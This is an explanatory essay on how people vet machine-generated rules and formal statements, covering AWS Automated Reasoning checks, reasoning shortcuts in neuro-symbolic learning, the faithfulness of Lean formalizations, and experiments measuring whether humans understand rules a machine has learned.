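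The guide asks staff to check a draft for duplicate variables, such as `tenureMonths` and `monthsOfService`, rules that contradict each other, and rules that have lost a condition, such as one that now declares everyone eligible for leave. Staff also have to compare the draft with the document to see what is missing. Software can flag the contradictions and unused variables, but a person has to decide which of two conflicting rules is right.

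Reviewers who cannot read the formal notation can read each rule in structured English, which the service produces from fixed templates so that no LLM can distort the meaning. They can also consult a "fidelity report" that the service generates. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the report links every rule to the statements that support it and scores the rules from 0 to 1 on how well they cover the document and how accurately they represent it.

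Source context and plain language are much of what Zhang's participants had asked for. AWS recommends the report for the domain experts who wrote the original document, because they can check it without reading the logic. An expert who looks only at the links would see that the parental-leave rule came from the right sentence, but could easily miss that "at least" had become "more than". The accuracy score might reveal the error, but the service generates that score itself.

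Staff can also review rules by judging cases. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) demonstrates this with a mortgage policy. The service generates scenarios from the rules, and a person marks each one as possible or not. If a scenario shouldn't be possible, the person adds a comment, which the service can use to revise the rules. As in TEIRESIAS, the correction starts from a particular case.

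AWS went further in June 2026 with a workflow, described in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), in which customers write tests in ordinary language and the system works out how to change the rules so that the tests pass. This is close to what Michie recommended in 1985, and it has the same limitation as the Lego example, since passing the tests shows only that the rules handle the cases somebody thought to include.

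### What 99 per cent means

When someone asks the chatbot a question, several LLMs independently translate the question and answer into the variables of the rule set. A solver, a program that works out what follows from logical statements, then checks whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them, or depends on unstated information. AWS says that the translation can contain errors, but that the solver's step is mathematically sound if the translation is right. By default, the service treats a translation as reliable only if all the LLMs agree.

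The solver is useful because even a short policy can have consequences that are easy to miss. An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $50, or 75 per cent of that in the low season. Seniors get 40 per cent off, less if they pay partly with credits, and every discount carries a $10 fee. Credits cost 60 cents per dollar of value, and there is a 10 per cent tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season. The direct calculation gives (37.50 × 0.6 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75, so the chatbot answers no. But a senior who buys $15 of credits for $9 gets only 25 per cent off and still pays less overall:

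(37.50 × 0.75 + 10 − 15 + 9) × 1.1 ≈ $35.34

The solver found this case. Two Claude models from 2025 accepted the chatbot's answer, and a human reviewer could easily have done the same.

AWS's announcement promised "up to 99% verification accuracy" without defining the term. The measurements by An and colleagues, who work mostly at AWS, are more informative. They tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs, three times each, with rules that no person had vetted. Their main measure is what they call soundness:

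soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions) = 1 − 10/1,689 ≈ 99.4%

This measure counts every answer the service did not approve as a success, so a service that approved nothing would score 100 per cent. In the test, the service approved 179 answers, and 10 of them, about one in 18, were wrong. It approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, a recall of 14.9 per cent. Its ordinary accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4 per cent.

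An and colleagues acknowledge that a system can score well on soundness by abstaining, so they also report recall. They argue that a company running a chatbot cares most about how often a customer receives a wrong approval, and that an unapproved answer can go back to the LLM for revision or on to a support agent. This is a reasonable defence for a bank or an airline, but low recall can create work for people, which the headline figure doesn't measure. The test also may not reflect real use, because the researchers made most of the wrong answers by mechanically altering correct ones.

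A separate case study of Ryanair's refund policy tested the effect of human review. Several person-hours of vetting raised soundness from 96.8 to 100 per cent and recall from 25 to 45.5 per cent. Across 62 test items, wrong approvals fell from two to none and correct approvals rose from 11 to 20. Only about a third of the tests were held out during vetting, so some of the improvement may come from reviewers fixing cases that were later scored. Even so, the gain in recall is large enough that vetting probably helped.

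The reviewers' most important work was on the policy itself. The policy offers a refund if a flight is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether this applies to passengers who travelled anyway. It also doesn't specify what happens if a relative dies on the day of travel rather than before it. More skilful translation can't answer these questions, because the document doesn't contain the answers. Whoever writes the rule has to choose an answer, and that choice determines who gets a refund. Ideally the airline would choose knowingly, but if nobody notices the ambiguity, an LLM will choose without flagging it.

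Other faults came from the drafting. The policy begins by denying refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions much later. The LLM had turned the opening sentence into a rule without exceptions. When a test answer correctly stated that a passenger refused boarding could get a refund, the service reported a contradiction and displayed the two conflicting rules, so the reviewer knew where to look.

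The several person-hours spent on the whole policy are hard to compare with the roughly four spent on each SACON rule, because Ryanair had already written its policy down, while SACON's builders had to work out their rules from what an engineer knew. An and colleagues also don't report how long it would have taken to write the refund rules by hand, so the labour saved is unknown, as it is for OntoAgent.

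People still make some decisions that the rules don't cover. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that an answer mentioning a fake doctor's note can count as valid if the rules have no variable for whether a note is fake. Someone has to think of adding that variable. The service reports its findings but doesn't block answers, so the company must decide in advance whether its chatbot should withhold a doubtful answer, rewrite it or ask the customer for more information.

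### Who decides what

In Baum and Laux's terms, staff are a gate for the AWS rule set as a whole, but not for each rule. The service does not apply the rules until someone attaches them to a chatbot, but vetting is optional, so a rule that nobody opened takes effect with the rest. In OntoAgent's design, a person is a gate only for the entries that the checks flag.

The table compares these two systems with MYCIN. The OntoAgent column describes the intended procedure, which the experiment tested only in part.

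| Decision | Manual: MYCIN | Assisted: Automated Reasoning checks | Largely automatic: OntoAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system should cover | Expert and knowledge engineer | The company, by choosing documents and giving instructions | The developers |
| Whether something is missing | Expert, usually after a wrong answer | Staff, with help from failed tests and the coverage score | The language analyser |
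| Which concepts to use | Expert and knowledge engineer | The LLM; staff can merge, delete or predefine them | The LLM, which reuses a concept or creates one |
| How to word the entry | Knowledge engineer | The LLM; staff can edit | The LLM |
| What an ambiguous source means | Expert | Staff if they notice the ambiguity, otherwise the LLM | The LLM |
| Whether to allow an exception | Expert | Staff, often after the software reports a conflict | A person, after the system flags a contradiction |
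| Whether the entry goes into use | Knowledge engineer and expert, after rerunning old cases | Staff, for the rule set as a whole | The system, if the entry passes every check |

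## What can an automatic check not settle?

OntoAgent accepts any lexicon entry that passes its checks, including entries with errors the checks miss. Symbolic checks can establish two kinds of result. A consistency check shows that an entry does not contradict the knowledge base, and a derivation check, such as Lean's, shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. Programs perform both checks far more reliably than people.

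Both kinds of check can pass even when the constraints or premises are false, the concepts don't mean what people think they mean, or the formal statement doesn't express what somebody wanted.

### Consistent and false

Suppose an ontology of geography requires every country to have exactly one capital, which must be a city in that country. The knowledge base records Sydney and Canberra as cities in Australia, but no capital. An LLM misreads a travel article and proposes:

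`capital(Australia) = Sydney`

Suppose someone enters the wrong city as Australia's capital. The entry satisfies every constraint in the ontology, so it passes. If someone later enters Canberra, the checker reports a conflict, because Australia would have two capitals. The two entries can't both be true, but nothing in the ontology shows which one is false. A system that keeps whichever entry it accepted first will reject Canberra.

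Adding constraints catches more errors, but a consistency check cannot establish that an entry is true if the entry adds information. If a knowledge base K rules out the negation of a new entry e, then K already implies e, and e adds nothing. So when e does add information, its negation is also consistent with K and would have passed the same check. To find out which is true, someone or something has to look outside the knowledge base.

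The constraints may also be false. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) uses BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam pictures labelled with the right driving action and the reasons for it. Before any training, the researchers compared an expert's stopping rule with the labels and found that they agreed in 97.1 per cent of cases. In the remaining cases either the rule or a label is wrong, and a program that treats the rule as certain will follow it regardless. The main experiments used six concepts. For a version with 21, the researchers left out written constraints because the labels did not support the ones they audited.

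### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Even if the car's stopping rule is correct and the car always stops when it should, the network's `red_light` output may not mean that the light is red. Labelling every traffic light and pedestrian in the training pictures is expensive, so people often label only the right action, stop or go, and the network has to learn the concepts from that. Because the rule requires the car to stop for both red lights and pedestrians, a network that outputs `red_light` whenever either is present gets every action right.

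Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut: a hybrid system satisfies its rules and gives right answers while its concepts mean the wrong things. A small example uses two handwritten bits and the operation XOR, which gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose a system learns only from the XOR label, and comes to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

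| True bits | Correct label | Bits the system reads | Label the system gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

All the labels are correct even though every concept is wrong, because flipping both concepts leaves their XOR unchanged: (1 − c₁) XOR (1 − c₂) = c₁ XOR c₂. More training pictures would not help, since the table already covers every possible case.

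The general condition is short. Let g be the true concepts, α(g) the concepts the system reads, and β the function that applies the rules to concepts and returns a label. A shortcut is any α that the network is able to learn, other than the correct reading α(g) = g, such that:

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

This makes it possible to count shortcuts. In the XOR task, 00 and 11 share a label, and so do 01 and 10. The network can read each of the four combinations in two ways without changing its label. That gives 2⁴ = 16 readings, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. If the same network has to read each bit separately, the only remaining shortcut is the double flip in the table.

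Shortcuts also turn up in practice. For *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), Marconato and three colleagues trained three kinds of hybrid system on the XOR of three bits, using every possible combination. They collected 30 models of each kind that had learned the labels almost perfectly, and all 90 had taken a shortcut. When the systems had to treat each bit separately, none took one. This is because, at least if the same network reads each bit, swapping 0 and 1 flips all three bits and reverses their XOR, so the result no longer matches the label. A system that reads the bits together can flip just two, which leaves the XOR unchanged.

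The same researchers also trained systems to add two handwritten digits, showing them only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. One system scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. (These are F1 scores, which account for both missed and false identifications.) It misread almost every digit but still got almost every sum right, even though it read the digits separately.

Driving scenes are harder still. Six yes-or-no concepts have 64 possible combinations, and a single stop-or-go label does little to separate them. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) tested DeepProbLog, a widely used hybrid system, on BDD-OIA with 21 concepts. Its F1 score for the concepts was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the error is probably due to ordinary difficulty in recognising things in street scenes rather than to shortcuts.

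Marconato and colleagues accept that shortcuts do no harm if people need only accurate answers and conditions stay the same. Shortcuts can do harm when somebody reads the explanation or changes the rules. A car that stops for a pedestrian and reports a red light has given a false reason. If engineers then adapt its software for an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are people in the road. The new rule is correct, so an engineer who read it would find nothing wrong. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would be no more reliable, because it would apply to whatever makes the network output `pedestrian`.

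### How many labels it takes

Software can detect some of this risk before training. The tool countrss estimates how many shortcuts a task allows. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that a task can be free of shortcuts only if no swap of two concepts turns one valid reading into another. The two-bit task fails this test because swapping 0 and 1 leaves the labels unchanged. A task that passes can still have shortcuts.

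The most direct remedy is for people to label the concepts. The number of labels needed depends heavily on the network's design. If a network reads the two bits of the XOR task together, there are 16 possible readings. Each labelled combination halves that number, so people must label all four to leave only the correct reading. If it reads each bit separately, one labelled bit is enough. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, and 21 yes-or-no driving concepts have about two million combinations.

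Andolfi and Giunchiglia reduced the labelling by giving each concept a few labelled pictures as prototypes. The network converts every picture into a list of numbers and assigns it to the concept whose prototypes have the most similar numbers. On the addition task, one labelled picture per digit raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 0.04 to 0.96. For BDD-OIA, they labelled 126 pictures for all 21 concepts, a total of 2,646 judgements, and the score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16. Even that gain is uncertain, because the scores varied between runs by about as much as the average score. The method's guarantee assumes that pictures of the same concept form clear clusters, which is plausible for digits but doubtful for street scenes.

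Another remedy is to train the system on a second task that uses the same concepts. Marconato and colleagues give a toy example with two pairs of digits, 4 and 5, which add up to 9, and 3 and 2, which add up to 5. A system that reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 gets both sums right. Training on the products as well, 20 and 6, rules out that reading. It doesn't rule out swapping 4 with 5 and 2 with 3, because neither sums nor products depend on the order of the digits. Marconato and colleagues overlook this swap when they write that only the correct reading remains. A further label showing which digit in each pair is larger would exclude it. If specialists can overlook a shortcut with four digits, people designing a real task probably will too. Still, the approach worked well in the 2023 experiments, where concept scores were practically zero after training on sums alone and above 98 out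 of 100 after training on both sums and products.

People can sometimes add a constraint instead. If the ontology rules out a light that is red and green at once, a network can no longer output `red_light` for a pedestrian who appears next to a green light. Someone has to notice that the constraint is missing, and the method doesn't work for addition, because there is nothing to add to the rules of arithmetic. Training the network to reconstruct the picture from its concepts takes less work. This discourages it from merging two digits into one, but not from swapping them. Marconato and colleagues' overview lists ten remedies. Researchers had tested four of them on BDD-OIA, including concept labels and prototypes, and none removed every shortcut.

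Where shortcuts remain, a system can at least show people which concepts to distrust. Its confidence scores are a poor guide, because hybrid systems tend to give very high scores to concepts they have misread. A method called bears trains several networks and pushes each towards a different shortcut. All of them give the right actions, so if they disagree about a concept, the action labels are not enough to determine it. In the driving example, the networks would agree about green lights and disagree about pedestrians and red lights, and people could then focus their labelling on those two. In experiments, this reduced the number of concept labels needed, which makes it one of the more promising uses of people's limited time.

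The problem gets worse when machines learn the rules as well as the concepts, because errors in one can compensate for errors in the other. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) found these joint shortcuts to be very common in simulations. Of the remedies tested, only contrastive learning helped, and only partly. This method trains a network to find the same concepts in altered versions of the same picture.

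### The theorem somebody meant

Translating a claim into formal language creates a similar gap, because the statement Lean certifies may not match the intended claim. Researchers call this match faithfulness, and *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) treats it as independent of truth. A false conjecture is still false when translated faithfully, and an unfaithful translation of a hard conjecture may be true and easy to prove.

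Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, describe a theorem from a Lean project on statistical learning. It concerns a series of random gains and losses, like a gambler's results in successive rounds of a fair game. In the intended version, the gambler learns each result only after the round, and the expected result, given everything known beforehand, is zero. An early Lean version instead required the result of each round to be known before it began. The expected value of a known number is the number itself, so:

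E[Xₖ | Fₖ] = Xₖ = 0

Here Xₖ is the result of round k and Fₖ is the information available before it. The theorem therefore covered only games in which nobody ever wins or loses anything. The project later repaired the theorem in a change titled "Fix vacuity in empirical-Bernstein CS".

Faults like this are hard to see because the meaning of a formal statement is spread across the definitions it uses. In a Lean project on Brownian motion, the main theorem depends on 227 linked definitions and results. A tool called Lean Compass reduces these to the 14 that a person needs to read to check the theorem's meaning. A specialist can manage that much reading, and it is much less than reading the proof.

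Famous conjectures can be easier to check because their statements are short and many people have looked at them. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all zeros of the zeta function have real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at the negative even integers. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but according to the documentation of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, the formal version assigns it a value there. If that value were zero, 1 would look like a counterexample, so a reader still has to check that the formal statement rules this out.

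Qiu and colleagues collected 197 formal statements from 18 Lean projects and classified 110 as unfaithful. They searched the projects' histories for signs of repairs, so this proportion doesn't estimate the error rate for Lean projects in general. The most common fault, in 48 statements, concerned the conditions under which the theorem applies, as in the gambling example. Another 30 had a wrong formula or quantity. Not every mismatch is an oversight. One of OpenAI's machine-written manuscripts requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape made of points, edges and triangles, but its Lean version omits the requirement, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges.

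Program specifications have the same problem. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports a test on hundreds of real bugs in large Java projects. LLMs wrote postconditions, which state what must be true after code has run, and these caught one bug in eight. The models included GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so current ones would probably do better, but the result shows that a specification can be correct and still too weak to rule out the bug that matters.

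A specification may also be wrong in a way that hides a fault in the code. If an LLM writes the specification after reading faulty code, the specification may describe what the code does rather than what it should do, and the verifier will then approve the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) points out that studies of specifications generated from code commonly assume the code is correct and count the verifier's approval as success.

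### Checking the checkers

Some of the work of judging meaning is mechanical. Rute (2025) describes a proposal on the Lean community's forum to put open problems into standalone files, so that anyone claiming a solution could find out immediately whether their proof had changed the statement or assumed extra axioms. People would have to check each statement carefully only once, and software could compare every later proof with it.

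Comparing a formal statement with ordinary language is harder. In *claimcheck*, Amster and Baker (2026) use one model to translate the formal text back into English and another to compare the result with the original requirement. The translating model is not given the requirement, which presumably keeps it from reading the intended meaning into the formal text. *FaithSieve* (2026) describes a checker that scores several aspects of a translation but, whatever the average score, rejects any translation that proves the converse, assumes what it was supposed to prove, or changes the conclusion.

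Qiu and colleagues tested six models on their 197 statements. The most accurate, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7 per cent of them correctly with a brief instruction. Their figures imply that it missed 21 of the 110 unfaithful statements and wrongly flagged 12 of the faithful ones. A more detailed prompt reduced the misses to 8 but raised the false alarms to 39, close to half of the faithful statements. If these rates held where one statement in 20 was unfaithful, the detailed prompt would flag about 480 of every 1,000 statements, only 46 of them correctly. People would then have to separate the correct flags from the false ones. The share of correct flags may be higher in practice, because the benchmark contains many cases that differ only slightly from a faithful version.

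A model can also give a wrong reason for a right verdict. With the detailed prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol identified 101 unfaithful cases, and its reasons matched the reference explanation in 92 of them. In one case, the source theorem required a number system with subtraction and the Lean version did not, but the model dismissed this fault by wrongly arguing that the Lean conditions guaranteed subtraction anyway. A system with just 0 and 1, with "or" as addition, meets those conditions but lacks subtraction, because 1 or x is always 1, so nothing added to 1 gives 0. Someone who followed the model's explanation to repair the theorem would have left this fault in place.

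The reference verdicts also came largely from a model. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, proposed them and assessed whether the reasons matched, while a human annotator judged the cases where Astra's verdict was uncertain. If two models from the same company make the same mistake, the benchmark counts it as a correct answer. The 82.7 per cent therefore partly measures agreement between models, and adding a third model would not fix this unless its errors were different.

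Machine review is still useful because it finds most of the unfaithful statements in a difficult collection, and it will probably improve. But even a perfect machine reviewer could only compare the formal statement with the written description. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) notes that a user's description may leave out part of what they want. If the formal statement leaves out the same part, comparing the two won't reveal the omission.

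Where the regress stops depends on what is in doubt. For a factual entry such as Australia's capital, it stops at evidence about the world. A machine can often gather that evidence by consulting an official record or taking a measurement, so a person does not need to check every fact. However, someone has to decide which sources to trust.

Whether a label such as `pedestrian` is correct ultimately depends on how people use the word. A machine can supply the labels if it has learned that usage well enough, but whether it has must also be tested. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026), a model that processes both pictures and text had an accuracy of 0 per cent on the concepts in a driving dataset. Training on correct concept labels raised its accuracy to 37 per cent.

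Checking a specification ends with someone who is entitled to decide what the system should do, and they may not have decided yet. Ryanair may have had no intention for a translation to match in cases its refund policy didn't cover. An LLM can point out such a gap and work out what each reading would cost, but the airline still has to choose one.

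## Can people understand rules that a machine has learned?

An airline choosing between two readings of its refund rule needs someone who understands what each reading would do. Researchers often check understanding by asking people whether they understand. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) showed 12 people two explanations produced by a program and asked whether each one made sense. For each explanation, nine of the 12 gave a plain yes. Such answers show whether people feel they understand, but someone can feel sure they understand a rule and still misapply it to the next case.

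In 1988, Michie proposed three increasingly demanding criteria for machine learning. Under the weak criterion, a program's predictions only have to improve as it receives more data. The strong criterion also requires the program to output what it has learned in symbolic form. The ultra-strong criterion adds that the program must teach the result to people, who must then perform better than people who studied only the data. A network that gets better at recognising pedestrians meets the weak criterion, and an ILP program that prints the lego rule meets the strong one. Quinlan's 177-node chess tree also meets the strong criterion, but it would probably have failed the ultra-strong one because it baffled a chess master.

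### Comprehension as a score

For almost thirty years, apparently nobody tested a system against the ultra-strong criterion, mainly because there was no way to measure how well people comprehend a rule. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues adapted a measure from schoolchildren's reading tests. They defined a rule's comprehensibility as the mean accuracy with which people apply it to new cases after studying it briefly and without seeing it again.

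From this, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, derived a measure of how much an explanation helps:

explanatory effect = mean performance on new cases after studying the machine's explanation − mean performance after studying the examples alone

The two figures come from separate groups, one that studies only the examples and one that studies the machine's explanation. If the first group gets 60 per cent of new cases right and the second gets 75 per cent, the effect is +15 percentage points and the explanation is beneficial. If the second group gets 50 per cent, the effect is −10 points and the explanation is harmful. An effect of zero is harder to interpret, because it may mean that nobody understood the explanation or that everybody had already worked out the rule from the examples.

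### A made-up chemistry

Muggleton and colleagues tested the ultra-strong criterion on 43 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, all of whom knew some logic and the programming language Prolog. The students read about a fictitious laboratory that had observed 21 reactions of two kinds, `q1` and `q2`, between substances with names like `aa` and `ag`. Ten further results recorded whether particular pairs of substances were "exothermic". An ILP program called Metagol had learned four one-line rules from such data. One of them was:

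`exothermic(X,Y) :- q1(X,Z), q2(Z,Y).`

One of the four rules makes X and Y an exothermic pair if a `q1` reaction leads from X to a substance Z and a `q2` reaction leads from Z to Y. The other three cover `q2` followed by `q1`, `q1` twice and `q2` twice. Together, the rules mean that a pair is exothermic if exactly two reactions, of either kind, lead from the first substance to the second. The researchers had disguised a family tree, in which `q1` stood for father, `q2` for mother and `exothermic` for grandparent.

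Twenty-two students first tried to find the rules themselves, and only one succeeded. The other 21 answered 1.76 of seven test questions correctly on average. After they had seen Metagol's rules, they answered 5.24 correctly. The second group of 21 students, who received the rules without trying to find them, averaged 4.33. Comparing the separate groups, as the formula requires, gives:

explanatory effect = 4.33 − 1.76 = 2.57 questions out of 7, or about 37 percentage points

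This leaves out the student who found the rules and got every question right. Including that student raises the baseline to 2.0 and lowers the effect to 33 points, which is still large.

However, the baseline was low partly because of how the test worked. Five questions were true-or-false and two had four options, so guessing every answer would get three right on average. The students without rules scored lower, presumably because many of them chose "don't know" or had settled on a wrong theory. Those who received the rules straight away scored only 1.33 above the level expected from guessing. The rules clearly helped, but even students trained in logic often made mistakes with four short lines of rules.

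### Unfamiliar names

An ILP program sometimes invents a predicate, a new term that makes its rules shorter, but it cannot supply the name people would use for that term. In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues asked 78 Osnabrück students about four family relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. They labelled each relation `p` and gave its rules, which used `father` and `mother` for some students and `q1` and `q2` for others. For half the relations, each student's rules also used an invented predicate, `p1`, which meant parent.

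The invented predicate mostly made no clear difference to students' scores, even though it reduces the definition of great-grandparent from eight rules to three. The strongest evidence of a benefit was weak (p = 0.09) and came from great-grandparent with unfamiliar names, when students had not been asked to think about the meaning first. A shorter definition saves reading, but the reader has to work out what the new term means. Familiar names raised the average score for all four relations, although the difference was statistically significant only for grandfather.

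The researchers also asked the students to give each relation a meaningful name:

| Relation | Students who named it correctly, of 78 | Their mean score, out of 7 | Mean score of those who named it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who could name a relation answered more questions about it correctly. But asking them to name it first did not generally raise their scores, so being able to name a relation is probably more a sign of understanding it than a cause.

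Ancestor was the hardest relation, although its definition has half as many rules as the long version of great-grandparent. The definition is recursive because it describes an ancestor as a parent, or a parent of an ancestor. A reader has to apply it repeatedly while keeping track of the generations. Fatigue may explain some of the difficulty, because ancestor always came last.

The experiment did not fully follow the researchers' definition of comprehensibility. The page with the first question repeated the rules, so the scores partly measure whether students could follow a rule in front of them. Following a visible rule is arguably closer to what a reviewer does at work, but it makes the scores hard to compare with those from trials that relied on memory.

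### When an explanation makes people worse

Ai and Muggleton's team wanted to know whether explanations could do harm. In three early trials, they used machine-learned rules to teach people to play noughts and crosses, and found no consistent effect. They suspected that the adults already knew the game too well and that the schoolchildren had too much to take in.

The Island Game is a disguised version of noughts and crosses. It has three islands with three territories each, and every territory has one or more resources. A player wins by occupying a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets correspond exactly to the rows, columns and diagonals of noughts and crosses, but few people notice.

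An ILP program, MIPlain, learned rules for winning in one, two or three of the player's own moves. Its main shortcut was to count pairs. A pair is two of a player's pieces in a winning set whose third place is free. The rule for a two-move win is to make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, so you win with the other. The rule for a three-move win is to create one pair that, once your opponent is forced to block it, leaves you able to win in two moves.

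The researchers recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and analysed the results of the 58 whose initial scores were close to average. Each participant answered 15 questions, studied nine training examples with the right answers, and then answered 15 more. Half also saw explanations of the examples in words and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules.

The explanations made no difference to one-move wins. On two-move wins, people who had seen explanations did better than those who had not (p = 0.028). On three-move wins, the two groups started level, but those who saw explanations got worse (p = 0.005). Ai and colleagues think people picked up only part of the long rule, and that this part misled them.

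### How long a useful rule can be

To explain these results, the researchers proposed two limits, which they call a cognitive window. Michie had suggested a similar "human window" for programs that strike the right balance between how much a person has to remember and how much they have to calculate.

The first limit is on length. Ai and colleagues treat a learner as someone searching through possible rules, and they estimate the number of possibilities as:

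number of possible rules = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here n is the number of clauses (single if-then lines) in the rule, m is the number of templates a clause can follow, p is the number of available terms and j is the largest number of conditions in a clause. In the Island Game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two clauses allow 1,024 possible rules, and four allow about a million. The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out in full, which allows about 34 billion. If the number of possible rules exceeds what a group of people can search, the explanation is expected to harm them.

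The second limit is on the memory needed to apply the rule. The researchers count the symbols a person must keep in mind at each step. A board takes 10 symbols, one for each of its nine places and one for the board itself, and working out a single move takes 34. An explanation can help only if applying it takes fewer symbols than solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. For one-move wins, the explanation amounts to looking for a winning move, which people do anyway. For two-move wins, counting pairs saves them from checking the opponent's possible replies.

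The window fits the results well, but it has not been tested rigorously. The researchers estimated that Mechanical Turk workers can manage two clauses and a small group of students four, but they based these estimates on strategies that participants described in the same study. The three-move positions were also the hardest in the game, so the trial cannot separate the effect of rule length from that of task difficulty. The memory count treats spotting a pair as a single step, although a beginner may find this the hardest part.

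Other research gives some support to the idea that useful explanations have a maximum length. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and others with 100 people. Longer explanations, repeated variables and a larger number of separate ideas made people slower and less satisfied. But people who are slower and less satisfied may still understand an explanation, and the same review cites a survey that found the results of user studies often inconsistent. Such a limit seems likely, but the figures of two and four clauses are not reliable.

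For two-move wins, only two of the 37 written descriptions from workers who had seen explanations met the researchers' standard for a good answer, compared with one of 33 from workers who had not. Explanations can apparently improve people's play without enabling them to describe what they are doing.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) found a similar gap in a larger experiment that used heatmaps instead of rules as explanations. The heatmaps highlighted the parts of the data that supposedly mattered, and 200 people tried to predict an AI's decisions after seeing them. Only 37 could name the pattern behind the decisions, including 14 of the 51 people whose heatmaps were entirely correct. Predicting decisions may be enough for someone who uses a system, but someone who must correct its rules has to be able to say what is wrong with them.

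### Teaching in steps

If a rule is too long to learn at once, a teacher can divide it into parts. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tried this with merge sort in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*. Merge sort works by repeatedly combining small sorted lists into larger ones, so someone who can already merge two sorted lists has less left to learn. The sorting rule that an ILP program learned had three clauses if the program already had a rule for merging and five if it did not.

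Participants had to put pictures of fruit in order of weight. They could not see the weights but could compare two fruits at a time on a balance. Half learned to merge before learning to sort, and the rest learned in the opposite order. Within each half, some people received explanations of merging based on the learned rules. The researchers recruited 124 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed 79 who scored near the average on a reasoning test, which left about 20 in each of the four groups. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely its order matched the correct one.

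People who learned merging before sorting did significantly better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on either task. The cognitive window predicts no effect on merging, because the learned rule took no less effort to apply than the obvious method. The researchers therefore counted the merging result as confirming their theory, but the confirmation is weak because a trial this small would often miss a modest benefit.

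Ai and colleagues also compared the order in which people weighed the fruits with the steps of standard sorting methods. Among the 20 people who learned merging first, with explanations, the number who used something like quick sort at least once rose from 7 in training to 13 in the test. Quick sort is an efficient method that divides the items into those lighter and heavier than a chosen one, then repeats this within each part. None of these people had a background in programming. The researchers conclude that explanations helped people adopt better strategies.

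The evidence for this is thin. Among those who learned merging first without explanations, the number using something like merge sort, which is also efficient, rose from 2 of 20 to 9. This group also scored no worse, averaging 0.87 when using merge sort and 0.83 otherwise, while the group with explanations averaged 0.83 when using quick sort and 0.73 otherwise. The researchers also singled out the strategy whose use had grown most in each group, which makes chance changes look more meaningful than they are. The result on teaching order is more convincing, and suggests that people can understand a larger set of rules if they learn them in the right order.

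### Explanations written by language models

In the earlier trials, experts had to write new templates for every subject to turn the learned rules into ordinary language. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used LLMs for this work in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. Participants had to choose the first test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. If any one of eight components could be faulty, a test that divides them into four and four gives one bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no result can provide. A split of two and six gives 0.81 bits, and one and seven gives 0.54. Participants were scored on how the information from their test compared with that from the best test available.

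An ILP program called Hopper learned a strategy for choosing tests. Two LLMs specialised in code then described the learned rules in English, and a more general model combined their descriptions into an explanation. Three LLMs judged the results for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They preferred these combined explanations to those a single model wrote directly from the rules, and to the hand-written templates from the Island Game and the sorting trial.

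People chose the final explanations from the top-rated quarter. For one of the three lessons, they rejected other high-scoring explanations because these ignored the circuit's structure, which the researchers considered a critical error. So the judges had given high marks to explanations that would have taught the wrong strategy.

The researchers recruited 150 people online and analysed 144, after excluding six who took unusually long. Forty learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also received the LLM explanations, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. All then answered questions about circuits and about two related problems: finding a blockage in a system of water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

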